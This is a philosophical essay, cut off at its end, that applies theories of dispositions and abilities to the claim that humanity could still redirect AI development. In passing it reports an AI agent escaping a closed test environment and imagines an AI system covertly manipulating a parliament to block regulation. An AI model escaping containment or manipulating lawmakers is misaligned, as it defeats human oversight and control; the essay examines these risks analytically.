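# Could humans still redirect AI? Finks, masks and the philosophy of ability

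## The claim that humans could still change course, and the terms needed to judge it

People who want governments or companies to take a different path with artificial intelligence often say that humanity could still do so. They attribute to humanity an ability to redirect AI, meaning an ability to decide collectively to stop, slow or change its development or use, and to put that decision into effect. Their claim is hard to check because humanity has not yet used this ability on the scale they have in mind.

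Philosophers have theories about such powers, including how a thing can have a power it never shows, how something can destroy a power at the moment of use, and how something can block a power without removing it. C. B. Martin, Mark Johnston and David Lewis developed much of this theory using examples such as wires, cups and dishes. They did not themselves propose applying these distinctions to AI.

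### The claim in 2025 and 2026

In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Ben Rhodes (2026), a former US deputy national security adviser, attacked "the myth that we can do nothing". He published the essay in late September, after a week of meetings around the UN General Assembly. Rhodes wrote that company leaders and the government both make excuses. Company leaders say only the government can slow them down, the government says the market will set the pace, and both say a race with China means they could not stop even if they wanted to. He called this powerlessness "an illusion" and listed measures that people have discussed for years, including standard safety tests before a model's release and a duty to report worrying incidents.

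Some of the people building the technology talk in similar terms. On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and the president of OpenAI, called for "deliberate choices about the kind of world we want to build" in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Their strongest sentence, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quoted in full, begins "We would rather never build superintelligence". The alternative they reject is building it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its own future. (Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability.)

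Other versions of the claim include a deadline. Will Marshall (2026) wrote in TIME, in *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, that "we are approaching a point" at which key decisions across global society could pass from humans to machines. According to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), the historian told a London audience in October, "Right now, we are still in control", and added that wrong decisions could end this within a very short time. A year and a half earlier, in *Keep The Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) had urged humanity to "close the gates" to superintelligence, and to artificial general intelligence before it, while humans were still in control.

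Not everyone agrees. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recounted a conversation with an employee of a large AI lab who expected superintelligence to leave humanity permanently powerless. The employee described it as something "which we cannot stop at this point", and Teslo was struck by how casually he said so.

### Four things the claim can mean

"Could" is a loose word, and speakers who say that humans could still redirect AI may mean any of the following.

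1. The possibility reading: redirection is physically possible. No law of nature rules it out.
2. The conditional reading: if humans chose to redirect AI, they would succeed.
3. The standing reading: humans have the means and the standing to choose. They have enough information, and institutions with enough authority, to reach a decision that would count as theirs.
4. The likelihood reading: humans might well choose to do it.

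The possibility reading is very weak, since it is physically possible that every AI engineer in the world will resign next Tuesday. Arguments against inevitability often establish only this kind of possibility. The philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted*, pointed out that predictions are never facts. This is a good reason not to treat a forecast of superintelligence as settled, but it gives no reason to think that anyone could prevent superintelligence. Kate Devlin (2026), in *Down with AI doom*, objected to technological determinism, the idea that technology arrives and society then adapts to it. She wrote that it makes change "seem inevitable when it is actually a choice". She is right that people made the decisions behind today's AI, but it doesn't follow that the people now objecting to those decisions could reverse them, and Devlin herself described a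 public frustrated at having no say. In The Nerve, the journalist who hosted Harari's London event summed up the evening's message as "nothing is inevitable" and then, within two sentences, as "the future is ours to shape", although only the first claim follows from the failure of determinism.

Harari's wording, "If we make the right decisions, we can keep it like that," fits the conditional reading almost exactly. The excuse that Rhodes reported, that firms and governments could not stop even if they wanted to, denies the same conditional. The relevant evidence would concern compliance, rivals and whether anyone can detect hidden training runs. Rhodes's list of regulations and Aguirre's proposal for preventing artificial general intelligence are also relevant, because a workable plan is some reason to think that a decision would take effect, though it is much weaker evidence that anyone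 is in a position to adopt the plan.

Altman and Brockman's sentence is harder to place because it ranks two outcomes, and a farmer can prefer rain to drought without being able to make it rain. OpenAI does have some power to act on its preference when it comes to its own models. By its own account, which Constantin reported, the company suspended both the training and the testing of its strongest models in September, after an AI agent got out of a closed test environment. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve its security and the quality of its alignment work. These cases are real evidence that individual firms can slow down when they decide to, though that is a small ability. OpenAI described its pause as having come "at a real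 competitive cost", and it wants shared rules so that cautious labs do not fall behind.

For the industry as a whole, the standing reading is the one in doubt. Altman and Brockman left it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but society has no body that makes such decisions. Constantin noted that they did not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that labs followed it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it.

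Rhodes is pessimistic on the likelihood reading. He wrote of the "seeming unwillingness of leaders" to act, and supposed that things will go on as they are until people choose to regulate AI or a catastrophe forces them to. This is consistent with his attack on the myth of powerlessness, since a person can be able to give up smoking and still be very unlikely to do it. Readers who take comfort from "we could still change course" may be assuming the likelihood reading when the writer has argued only for the conditional one.

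Pessimists' claims are ambiguous in the same way. Teslo's acquaintance may have meant that measures would no longer work, or that nobody will agree to take any. He would need quite different evidence for each claim.

### The choosing step and the execution step

Rhodes wrote that the risks are growing faster than "our will and capacity to contain them". His distinction between will and capacity is useful because redirecting AI takes two steps. The choosing step leads from good reasons for redirecting AI to a decision to do so, and requires people to notice the danger, form a view of it, deliberate and agree. The execution step leads from that decision to its effect, and includes enforcement, catching cheats and, if necessary, switching machines off. The conditional reading concerns only the execution step, while the standing and likelihood readings concern the choosing step.

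A little arithmetic shows how much can hang on this. Let D stand for a decision to redirect AI and E for its taking effect. Then

P(D and E) = P(D) × P(E | D),

where P(E | D) is the probability of the effect given the decision. Suppose that a decision, once made, would have a 90 percent chance of working, and that the chance of anyone making it is 1 percent. The chance of redirection is then 0.9 percent. An optimist who quotes the 90 and a pessimist who quotes the 0.9 may agree about every fact. (The figures are invented for illustration.)

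Whether an obstacle affects the choice to stop AI or the execution of that choice depends on who is choosing. In the race with China, if the agent is the United States alone, a Chinese refusal to stop is an execution problem, because the United States has decided to stop but AI still advances. If the agent is humanity, the same refusal is a problem with the choice itself, because humanity has not decided to stop. People who argue about whether "we" could stop often have different groups in mind.

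### Dispositions, abilities and counterfactuals

A glass vase is fragile even if it sits safely on a desk for its whole existence. Fragility is a disposition, a property of responding in a certain way (breaking) to a certain trigger (a knock or a fall). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* observes that nothing about a thing's actual behaviour is ever necessary for it to have a disposition. This made dispositions look mysterious to many early twentieth-century philosophers, because these properties seemed to consist entirely of things that might happen but perhaps never would.

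Like a disposition, an ability can exist without being exercised, so someone sitting still can have the ability to raise an arm. But only agents have abilities, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. By this definition, speaking French is an ability, but understanding French is some other kind of power, since understanding a sentence is not typically something one does. Redirecting AI counts as an action, but whether humanity counts as an agent is a separate question.

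The distinction between general and specific ability also matters for the claim about AI. A trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and ball has the specific ability to serve, because she has everything she needs to do it now. Miles from any court and without a racquet, she keeps her general ability, because she still has the training, but she is in no position to serve. Similarly, a state with expert inspectors but no law letting them into data centres has only a general ability to inspect them. The word "still" in "humans could still change course" suggests the specific sense, since a general ability would offer little reassurance if humans had no opportunity to use it. General abilities also vary in range. A player who can serve only in still air on a good court has what the philosopher Simon Kittle calls a local ability. Humanity's ability to stop AI may be similarly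 local, if people could agree to do so only in the weeks after a disaster.

The other distinction, from Alfred Mele, is between simple and intentional ability. People have the simple ability to do whatever they in fact do, so someone who rolls a six with a fair die was able to roll a six. An intentional ability requires some control over the outcome. People who say that humans could still change course mean that humans could do it on purpose. They don't mean that humans could stop AI by fighting a war that happened to destroy the world's chip factories.

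Philosophers use counterfactual conditionals, such as "if the vase fell, it would break", to connect an unused power with what would happen if someone used it. On the account that Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, such a sentence is true if its consequent (the vase breaks) holds in the situations most similar to the actual one in which its antecedent (the vase falls) holds. One keeps the stone floor and gravity as they are, changes only what is needed to make the vase fall, and checks whether it breaks. Situations in which someone has first laid a mattress on the floor do not count, because they are less similar to the actual one.

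On this account, it makes no difference how remote the antecedent is. A vase locked in a bank vault is very unlikely to fall, but it would break if it did. In the same way, "if humans chose to stop AI, they would succeed" can be true however far humans are from choosing it. The conditional probability P(E | D) is usually defined as P(D and E) divided by P(D), so it is undefined when P(D) is zero, while the counterfactual may still be true or false. If the antecedent is impossible in the strictest sense, Lewis's account counts both "if humans chose to stop AI, they would succeed" and "if humans chose to stop AI, they would fail" as true by default, so neither is informative.

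People can also disagree about which situations are the most similar. If governments would agree to a halt only after an AI disaster had frightened all of them, they would probably enforce it. But if today's governments, with today's suspicions, signed a halt tomorrow, cheating seems much more likely. One person can therefore assert a conditional that another denies because they have imagined the decision coming about in different ways.

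### Finks, masks and mimics

Most philosophers now think that the conditional analysis of dispositions fails, because of three kinds of counterexample. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed a version of this analysis, on which an object has the disposition to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C were the case. On the parallel conditional analysis of abilities, an agent can do something if and only if the agent would do it if they chose or tried to.

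A fink is something that removes a disposition when the disposition's trigger occurs. For example, a glass might have a protector that instantly turns it to steel whenever a hammer is about to hit it. On the shelf, the glass is as fragile as any other, but it would not break if a hammer hit it, because by then it would be steel. C. B. Martin devised the original cases in 1957 and published them in 1994. In his example, a device attached to an electrical wire senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire. If the wire is live, the device makes it dead at that moment. The device can also work in reverse, making a dead wire live when a conductor touches it, so that the wire would conduct if touched although it is not live now. Some finks are familiar devices. As George Molnar remarked, a fuse makes a live wire go dead when a conductor touches it.

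A glass packed in styrofoam also survives the hammer, but for a different reason. The glass is still fragile, but the packing keeps it from breaking. Johnston introduced this kind of case in 1992 and called it masking. Similarly, an antidote can keep a poison from killing someone who has already swallowed it, even though the poison is as deadly as before.

Mimics produce the opposite error. A styrofoam dish is not fragile, but Lewis's 1997 paper *Finkish Dispositions* describes a Hater of Styrofoam, who recognises the sound of a styrofoam dish being struck, comes running and tears the dish apart. If someone struck the dish within the Hater's earshot, it would end up in pieces because of the Hater's temper, and its own structure would have little to do with it. Johnston had made the same point with a sturdy gold chalice and an angel who dislikes it and would make it shatter if it fell.

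| Object | Fragile before the blow? | Fragile as the blow lands? | In pieces afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary glass | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Glass that turns to steel (fink) | Yes | No | No |
| Glass packed in styrofoam (mask) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Styrofoam dish near the Hater (mimic) | No | No | Yes |

An onlooker sees only the last column, so neither a failed attempt nor a successful outcome proves whether the power was there.

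Finks, masks and mimics all have counterparts in AI policy, where the trigger is a decision. Suppose that a company's board has the power to halt a project, but the company's charter dissolves the board as soon as it votes for a halt. The charter is a fink. If the board keeps its power but a court suspends each of its orders, the court is a mask. For a mimic, suppose that a government with no power over AI companies announces a ban, and a rival state hears the news and disables the data centres for its own reasons. AI development stops after the decision, but the government never had the ability to stop it.

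Defenders of the simple view sometimes reply that the conditional has an unstated proviso, and means that the glass would break if struck, other things being equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on dispositions answers that packing material and fuses are normal, so a proviso about normal conditions does not exclude them. It adds that a proviso loose enough to exclude every awkward case risks reducing the analysis to the statement that the glass would break unless it didn't. The same problem can arise in politics, where "if we really wanted to, we would manage it" can be read so loosely that every failure counts as proof that people did not really want to. Some philosophers, including Lars Gundersen and Sungho Choi, still maintain that the counterexamples do not refute the simple analysis.

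### When AI shapes the wish

In each of these cases the trigger, such as the hammer blow or the board's vote, happens or is about to happen. A decision to redirect AI differs from a hammer blow because it has to come from people's own information, preferences and deliberation, all of which AI can affect.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) considered whether humans would notice themselves losing influence and coordinate to stop it, and answered "Not necessarily." They argued that companies that profit from replacing people with AI have an incentive to win over states and culture, and that their growing wealth gives them the means to shape policy and public opinion. No AI system has to seek power for this to happen. This is an argument about incentives, and showing how far the process has gone would take other evidence. But if they are right, the process also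 influences whether people want to stop it.

The law professor Thomas A. Smith describes a less noticeable way humans could lose control, in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026). Smith assumes that the machine's advice is reliably better than the decision-maker's own judgment, so following it is often rational. But over a career, and in institutions that ask for reasons only from those who depart from a recommendation, the habit of deferring may erode the capacities on which meaningful human control depends. Because each act of deference was sound, Smith expects little from exhortation, and most of the public statements about changing course amount to exhortation.

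Suppose the execution step still works: the laws are in force, inspectors have access, and a decision to stop AI would take effect within a month. Suppose also that AI has so shaped what people want, and how they think about it, that they never decide to stop it. They would still succeed if they chose to. How much of their ability to stop AI remains if AI shapes whether they want to use it?

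## The view that humans can redirect AI because they would succeed if they chose to

One answer is that humans keep all of their ability to redirect AI, even if they never choose to use it. On the conditional analysis, whether humans can stop AI depends only on whether they would stop it if they chose to, not on what has shaped their wishes.

Philosophers developed this analysis to deal with a puzzle about free will. If determinism is true, earlier causes settle every event, so it is unclear whether anyone could ever have acted differently.

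### From Hume to Ayer

David Hume gave the idea its classic form in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He wrote that liberty can only mean a power to act or not to act "according to the determinations of the will", so that a person may stay still or move, whichever they choose. Hume called this "hypothetical liberty" and thought that everyone has it except a prisoner in chains. He had earlier described a "liberty of spontaneity", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume on Free Will* explains as acting on one's own desires without external obstacles such as prison walls. A person can have either kind of liberty even if their will is caused.

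A few paragraphs before his definition, Hume describes a prisoner who sees that the gaoler's obstinacy rules out escape as surely as the walls do, and who would rather work on the stone than on the gaoler. By Hume's definition, the prisoner is not free to leave, but the stubborn gaoler is free to open the door because he would succeed if he chose to. In AI policy, a citizen facing legislators who will not act is like the prisoner, and the legislators are like the gaoler.

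G. E. Moore used this idea in his *Ethics* (1912) to explain what "could" means. In an example summarised by J. L. Austin in *Ifs and Cans* (1956), Moore could have walked a mile in twenty minutes that morning, but could not have run two miles in five. He did neither, but the two cases plainly differ. Moore suggested that "I could have" here means "I would have, if I had chosen". A determinist can agree, since a different choice would have been a different cause. Austin objected that "could" and "would" mean different things, since a man who could shoot someone within range would not necessarily do it. That counts against Moore's claim about meaning, but his two statements might still always be true or false together, which is all the analysis needs.

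In *Freedom and Necessity* (1954; reprinted in Watson's *Free Will*, 1982), A. J. Ayer argued that the opposite of freedom is constraint, and that not every cause is a constraint. For Ayer, a man could have acted otherwise if he would have done so had he chosen to, if his action was voluntary, and if nobody compelled him to choose as he did. A kleptomaniac, unlike an ordinary thief, would steal even if he resolved not to.

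The analysis that philosophers now discuss keeps only the first of Ayer's conditions:

S can do A if and only if S would do A if S tried to.

In symbols, with □→ for the counterfactual conditional:

Can(S, A) ⟺ (Try(S, A) □→ Do(S, A)).

Some versions have "chose" or "wanted" in place of "tried". According to Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021), in *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of ‘Can’*, the conditional approach was popular among naturalistically minded analytic philosophers until Austin and Keith Lehrer criticized it. Lehrer objected that an agent may be incapable of making the choice. Sekatskaya and Schurz defend a new version, which adds that a free action must fit the agent's personality. Kearl and Wallace, in *Agentive Modals and Agentive Modality*, grant that explaining powers in terms of conditionals would be a gain, because conditionals seem more familiar and less contentious.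 But they doubt that any such account will succeed, because the best recent ones already assume that agents are able to perform simple actions such as raising an arm.

### "Cannot" and "will not"

The analysis works for most everyday purposes. A healthy adult who tries to lift a suitcase will lift it, and one who tries to lift a grand piano will not, which matches what people say they can and cannot do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even philosophers who reject the analysis have to explain why it comes so close to the truth.

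This view also exposes the common mistake of concluding, from a prediction that no one will stop AI, that there is no point in deciding to stop it. Even a perfect forecast that no government will ever stop AI concerns what governments will choose, and it leaves open what would happen if they chose differently. Ayer made the general point when he wrote that people's actions "are causes as well as effects". To show that a decision to stop AI would be useless, someone would have to show that AI would go on even after the decision.

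Rhodes reported that some company leaders and officials say they could not stop even if they wanted to. By the conditional analysis, a company can stop a training run if its engineers would stop it on the board's order. Losing customers to a rival may be a good reason not to stop, but it does not make the company unable to. Ayer would allow one exception, for compulsion. A man with a pistol at his head can still refuse to obey, but Ayer counted him as compelled and thought him blameless if no reasonable person would be expected to refuse. A company that faced certain bankruptcy might have some claim to that defence, but not one that would only fall to second place.

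In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2011) argues that being unwilling to do something is different from being unable to do it. He is replying to people who reject demanding theories of justice because humans are too selfish to live up to them. He proposes that being able to do something means that one would "tend to succeed" if one tried and kept trying. This definition rules out flukes such as drawing the jack of hearts from a shuffled pack, which is possible, but which nobody is able to do because trying harder does not help.

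Estlund imagines a man called Joe who cares so little about other people that he is causally certain never to try to help his neighbour. Joe can still help her, since he would tend to succeed if he tried. Estlund also imagines Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the roadside and pleads that he is too selfish to bring himself to do anything else. Nobody would accept that his selfishness makes this permissible, even if everyone else were like Bill and made the same plea.

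If Estlund is right, legislators who can't bring themselves to offend a powerful industry are still able to regulate it, even if every legislator in the world is like them. He excludes phobias, addictions and compulsions from his argument, and allows that in those cases being unable to will something may remove the duty to do it. His argument therefore would not cover an influence on people's minds that worked like an addiction.

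Estlund's reasoning also relies on the moral premise that nobody has a duty to do what they cannot do. On that premise, if Bill's selfishness made him unable to stop dumping rubbish, he would have no duty to stop, which Estlund finds unacceptable. Someone who rejects the premise could say that Bill has a duty to stop even though he is unable to. Other philosophers have challenged Estlund's conclusion. In a reply to David Wiens, Estlund restated that being unable to bring oneself to do something does not entail being unable to do it. Nicholas Southwood argued that Estlund's objection to his opponents fails, but in a way that gives Estlund another means of resisting them.

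Even if Estlund is right about duty, that does not mean anyone should count on people to do what they are able to do. Estlund agrees, and calls a proposal for new institutions worthless if it ignores how people will behave. He borrows the case of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept and write a book review, but who will never write it if he accepts. Many philosophers think he therefore ought not to accept. A government considering a treaty to pause AI could be in a similar position. It may be able to sign and keep the treaty, and have a duty to do both. But if it will not keep the treaty, signing could do harm by leading other countries to rely on it to pause.

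### The levers that exist now

Anyone who uses the conditional analysis to conclude that humans can redirect AI also needs evidence that the conditional is true. "Trying to redirect AI" is too vague to test, because people can only do it by doing something more specific. Matthew Mandelkern and two co-authors published a refined version of the analysis in 2017 that takes account of this. On their version, S can do A if and only if there is some practically available action such that S would do A if S tried to do that action. For AI, the candidate actions are those that governments and companies could take.

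Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had legal powers to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, its AI Office may request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, and require measures to reduce risks. It may also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rules cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it has its headquarters, and The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information.

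The Commission has these powers, but it prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and may use its formal powers where those are not enough. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a further stage at which a provider can offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding instead of ordering a withdrawal. Wilson Sonsini describes restriction, withdrawal and recall as measures for serious cases. The conditional "if the Commission decided to remove a model from the European market, the model would go" is fairly credible, since a large company has much to lose by defying the Commission. But removal from the European market would not stop the company from training the model's successor in the United States or selling access to it in Asia.

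Other levers are physical or financial. Training the largest models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips. Few companies can make them, so governments can restrict exports, as the United States has done towards China since 2022. Large data centres need land, permits and a great deal of electricity, and authorities can withhold all of these. They also cost billions of dollars, which investors and lenders can refuse to provide. These levers affect future models more than existing ones. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, no export ban or planning decision can bring the copies back.

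Legislatures can create further ways to redirect AI. If a large supermajority in the US Congress wanted to shut down a particular AI model, and a supermajority of voters agreed, Congress could probably pass a law to do it, even against the president's wishes. Sceptics point out that a majority of citizens cannot reliably get a company to switch off a model, and certainly not quickly, because liberal democracies have procedures and protections that can delay or block it. A defender can answer that power has always been unevenly distributed among humans, and that this inability does not mean humanity as a whole has lost power.

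This argument depends almost entirely on the words "in the US Congress". It assumes that enough powerful people already want the law, when persuading them is most of the difficulty. It also assumes that companies and officials would obey the law after it passed. If more of the real power moved from officials to AI systems, a supermajority's votes could have less effect.

### The missed putt

On the conditional analysis, someone has an ability if and only if they would succeed on trying. The "only if" half, that anyone with the ability would succeed on trying, is open to doubt because golfers sometimes miss putts they are able to make.

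A good golfer tries an easy putt and misses. It is false that she would have made the putt if she had tried, because she did try and missed. Yet she was presumably able to make it, since she is good and the putt was easy.

Defenders of the analysis can reply, roughly as Don Locke did in 1962, that it concerns only specific ability, which is being in a position to do the thing here and now. On this view, the golfer keeps her general ability to sink such putts but lacked the specific ability when she missed. This is hard to accept, because she had a ball, a putter and a clear line to the hole, so she was as well placed as the tennis player at the service line. If missing shows that she lacked the specific ability, then nobody who tries and fails ever had it. Any regulator who bungled an inspection could then claim to have been unable to carry it out, and the analysis would lose much of its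 power to expose excuses.

Estlund's phrase "tend to succeed" fits the golfer better, since she does tend to sink easy putts. Romy Jaster's 2020 "success view" is more explicit. In simplified form, an agent has an ability if and only if they succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to act. A golfer who would sink nineteen out of twenty easy putts still has the ability when she misses one.

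By the same standard, a single failed AI treaty or successful recall would not prove whether governments are able to restrain AI. A golfer usually gets another hole, but if humanity has only one chance to stop a dangerous system, a good success rate across possible attempts is less comforting, because the actual attempt may fail. The rate also depends on which situations count as relevant, particularly on whether the decision follows a disaster.

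### If the levers work

If the levers do work, the view establishes the conditional reading of the claim about AI, at least for the people who hold the levers and the decisions that the levers can carry out. Officials could then no longer say that a decision to act would be pointless, and campaigners could concentrate on winning that decision.

The view would not show that anyone is likely to choose to redirect AI, or is in a position to make that choice. Rogers Albritton's work suggests one way to defend the analysis, which is to separate psychological from non-psychological ability and claim that the analysis is correct about the second. Humans might then have the full non-psychological ability to stop AI, because nothing outside their minds would prevent them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the ordinary notion of ability seems to include both kinds.

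Ayer himself did not think that the conditional was enough. He described a man over whom another person has gained "an habitual ascendancy". Nobody threatens or hypnotises this man, but he is so used to doing what the other person wants that he no longer deliberates about it. If he did choose to disobey, perhaps nothing would stop him. Ayer still denied that the man acts freely, because he has lost the power of choice. An official who weighs an AI system's advice before following it still has that power, but one who has followed such advice for so many years that he no longer considers doing anything else may well have lost it, even if he could overrule the system by pressing a key.

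## The view that the ability survives when something blocks its exercise

A glass packed in styrofoam would survive a hammer blow, but it is still fragile. Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara think that people can likewise keep an ability when something would stop them from using it. On their view, the conditional analysis fails for abilities for the same reason that it fails for fragility. If they are right, humans might fail every time they tried to stop AI and still have the ability to stop it.

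Randolph Clarke named this position the new dispositionalism in 2009. Its supporters, like Ayer, want to show that people can often act differently than they do, even if determinism is true. Earlier causes may guarantee that a lump of sugar never gets wet, but the sugar is still soluble. Similarly, someone whom earlier causes kept in a chair all afternoon may have been able to stand up.

### Fara, Vihvelin and Smith

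Fara's version, from 2008, is the simplest:

S has the ability to do A in circumstances C if and only if S has the disposition to do A when S tries to do A in C.

Fara replaces "would do A" in the conditional analysis with "has the disposition to do A", so someone can have an ability even if she would fail when she tried. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) give the example of someone who can do a handstand but is drunk or on a shaky boat. She would fall over if she tried, so the conditional is false. But she still has the ability, and she won't have to relearn it once she is sober or back on land.

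Vihvelin kept a conditional, but used a repaired one that Lewis had devised for dispositions. In simplified form, her 2004 formula (quoted in full in Whittle 2010, *Dispositional Abilities*) is that S has the ability to do X if and only if S has some intrinsic property B such that, if S tried to do X and kept B for long enough, the trying and B would together cause S to do X. (An intrinsic property is one that a thing has whatever its surroundings, such as a glass's molecular structure.) The words "and kept B" deal with finks, because a fink works by taking B away. If the glass that turns to steel kept its structure, the hammer would break it. A mask leaves B in place, so it needs a different treatment. Lewis suggested describing the trigger more carefully, so that a poison is something that kills a person who swallows it without the antidote.

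Vihvelin also treats choosing as an ability. On her account, the ability to choose for reasons is a bundle of dispositions, including the dispositions to form intentions in light of one's desires and beliefs and to reason about what to do. This account is useful for thinking about the choosing step in redirecting AI, because AI could damage some of these dispositions and leave the rest intact. For example, voters who get most of their beliefs from AI systems may still reason well from those beliefs.

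In *Rational Capacities* (2003), Smith distinguishes people who have a rational capacity but fail to exercise it from people who lack it, and holds only the first group responsible for the failure. Cohen and Handfield explain in *Finking Frankfurt* (2007) that he has two capacities in mind, forming correct beliefs about what is good or right and acting in line with those beliefs. For Smith, having these capacities depends on whether a person would get things right across a reasonably wide range of similar situations, not on how she would respond to a single trigger such as trying. A minister who misjudges one warning about AI may still have the capacity to judge such warnings, if she would have judged correctly with a clearer briefing or on a less busy day.

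Smith and Vihvelin hold that abilities depend only on an agent's intrinsic properties and the laws of nature. Fara allows that surroundings may matter too. The disagreement matters a great deal when an obstacle lasts for decades, though it matters little for a glass that spends a week in its packing.

### Jones and Black

The new dispositionalists have a reply to a famous story by Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt (1969) used the story in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* to attack the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise.

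Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not interfere unless he has to, so he waits and watches. He can tell what Jones is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one decision and never before the other. If Jones is about to decide against Black's wishes, Black will step in and make him decide, and act, as Black wants. Frankfurt lets the reader choose the method, suggesting a terrible threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Jones then decides, for his own reasons, to do what Black wants, and does it without Black stepping in.

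Frankfurt concludes that Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have prevented it. He also concludes that Jones is just as responsible as he would have been without Black, because Black did not influence what Jones did. If both conclusions are correct, responsibility does not require the ability to do otherwise.

Black is a standby intervener, someone who acts only if the agent is about to choose the unwanted option, and then prevents that choice. An AI system could play the same part. Suppose a company's system monitors a parliament and does nothing while most members oppose regulating AI. If a majority for regulation began to form, the system would launch a persuasion campaign good enough to break it up. The members vote against regulation for their own reasons, and the system does nothing. Could they have voted for regulation?

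The new dispositionalists would say that Jones keeps his ability to act otherwise. Fara calls Black "a potential masker" of that ability. Jones is disposed to act otherwise when he tries, and Black's presence doesn't remove this disposition, just as packing a glass doesn't remove its fragility. Smith calls Black "a standby cause" and thinks that anyone assessing Jones should ignore whatever lies outside the relevant parts of his brain, at least while it has no effect on him. Vihvelin agrees that Jones keeps the ability, because its intrinsic basis stays in place until Black tampers with it.

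Cohen and Handfield accept this answer for cases like Frankfurt's. In their version, Claudius has put a device in Laertes' brain that would force him to stab Hamlet if he wavered, but Laertes stabs Hamlet without wavering. They grant that Laertes could have refrained, just as a glass under a sorcerer's protection is fragile as long as nobody strikes it. They disagree with Smith about cases where the obstacle is part of the agent.

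Romy Jaster rejects the dispositionalist answer even for Jones. She argues that understanding how abilities work gives no reason to think that the ability free will requires is compatible with Black's presence. Jones has the general ability to decide otherwise, since he could do so on any ordinary day. But Vetter and Jaster note that free will may require the more specific ability to act otherwise in the agent's actual situation, where Jones would fail. Clarke and Whittle make similar criticisms.

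A dispositionalist might reply that "could have done otherwise" has several senses, and that Jones could have done otherwise in the sense that matters for responsibility. Kaiserman considers this reply in *Alternative possibilities in context* and concludes that it fails. In *Leeway Compatibilism and Frankfurt-Style Cases*, Yishai Cohen objects to Vihvelin's position by describing interveners who give an agent an ability. For instance, a small country might be able to inspect AI companies only because a large ally would send experts whenever the small country decided to inspect. If the ally's readiness to act can give the country an ability, it is harder to deny that Black's readiness to act can take one away.

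According to Franklin's review of her 2013 book, *Causes, Laws, and Free Will*, Vihvelin thinks people have free will because they have a bundle of dispositions and their surroundings contain no obstacles to using them. She does not claim that intact competence alone is enough for freedom.

Jaster's objection matters for AI because the claim that humans could still change course seems to be about specific ability. A parliament that would fail whenever it tried to regulate AI lacks that ability, however capable its members are. The dispositionalist can make the more modest claim that the members' competence is intact and would work if someone removed the system blocking it.

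### Counting the cases

David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed in 2008 that a disposition depends on what would happen across many cases. They define a C-case as a precise way in which the triggering condition C could occur under the actual laws of nature. For a falling glass, the C-cases cover every height from which it could fall, every angle and every surface. On their account, a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M in a suitable proportion of C-cases. A sturdy brick might shatter if someone hit its one weak spot, and a fragile glass might bounce if it landed in just the right way, but these cases are too few to change whether either object counts as fragile. A packed glass can still count as fragile too, because it could fall in a great many ways without any packing round it.

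Context determines which proportion is suitable. Whittle points out that people apply a different standard of fragility on a building site than in a china shop.

Jaster (2020) sets out the success view in *Agents' Abilities*. It has the same structure, with intentions in place of knocks and falls, and it allows a good golfer to miss an easy putt. It also makes ability a matter of degree. A pianist who would play a sonata well in 95 percent of the situations in which she meant to is better able to play it than one who would do so in only 60 percent. For a general ability, the relevant situations vary widely, and the ability becomes more specific as one holds more of the actual circumstances fixed, such as the shaky boat under the gymnast.

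A formula shows what an obstacle does to such a proportion. Let m be the share of relevant situations that contain the obstacle, s₀ the success rate without it and s₁ the success rate with it. The overall success rate is

s = (1 − m) × s₀ + m × s₁.

Suppose that a parliament trying to regulate AI would succeed 90 percent of the time without AI-driven lobbying and 10 percent of the time with it. If a tenth of the relevant situations contain such lobbying, the overall rate is 82 percent. If nine-tenths of them do, it is 18 percent, even though the members are no less competent. Someone who asks what the parliament can do today, with the lobbying going on, is treating m as 1 and will get the answer 10 percent. (These figures are invented, and since there are infinitely many possible situations, a real calculation would need some way to weight them.)

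The success rate that an ability requires varies with the task. Vetter and Jaster observe that Usain Bolt has the ability to run 100 metres in 9.58 seconds, although he almost always fails when he tries. They doubt that abilities are dispositions partly because a disposition has to manifest more reliably than that. If stopping AI is more like setting a world record than like sinking a putt, humanity could have the ability to do it and still be very likely to fail.

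### If AI only blocks the ability

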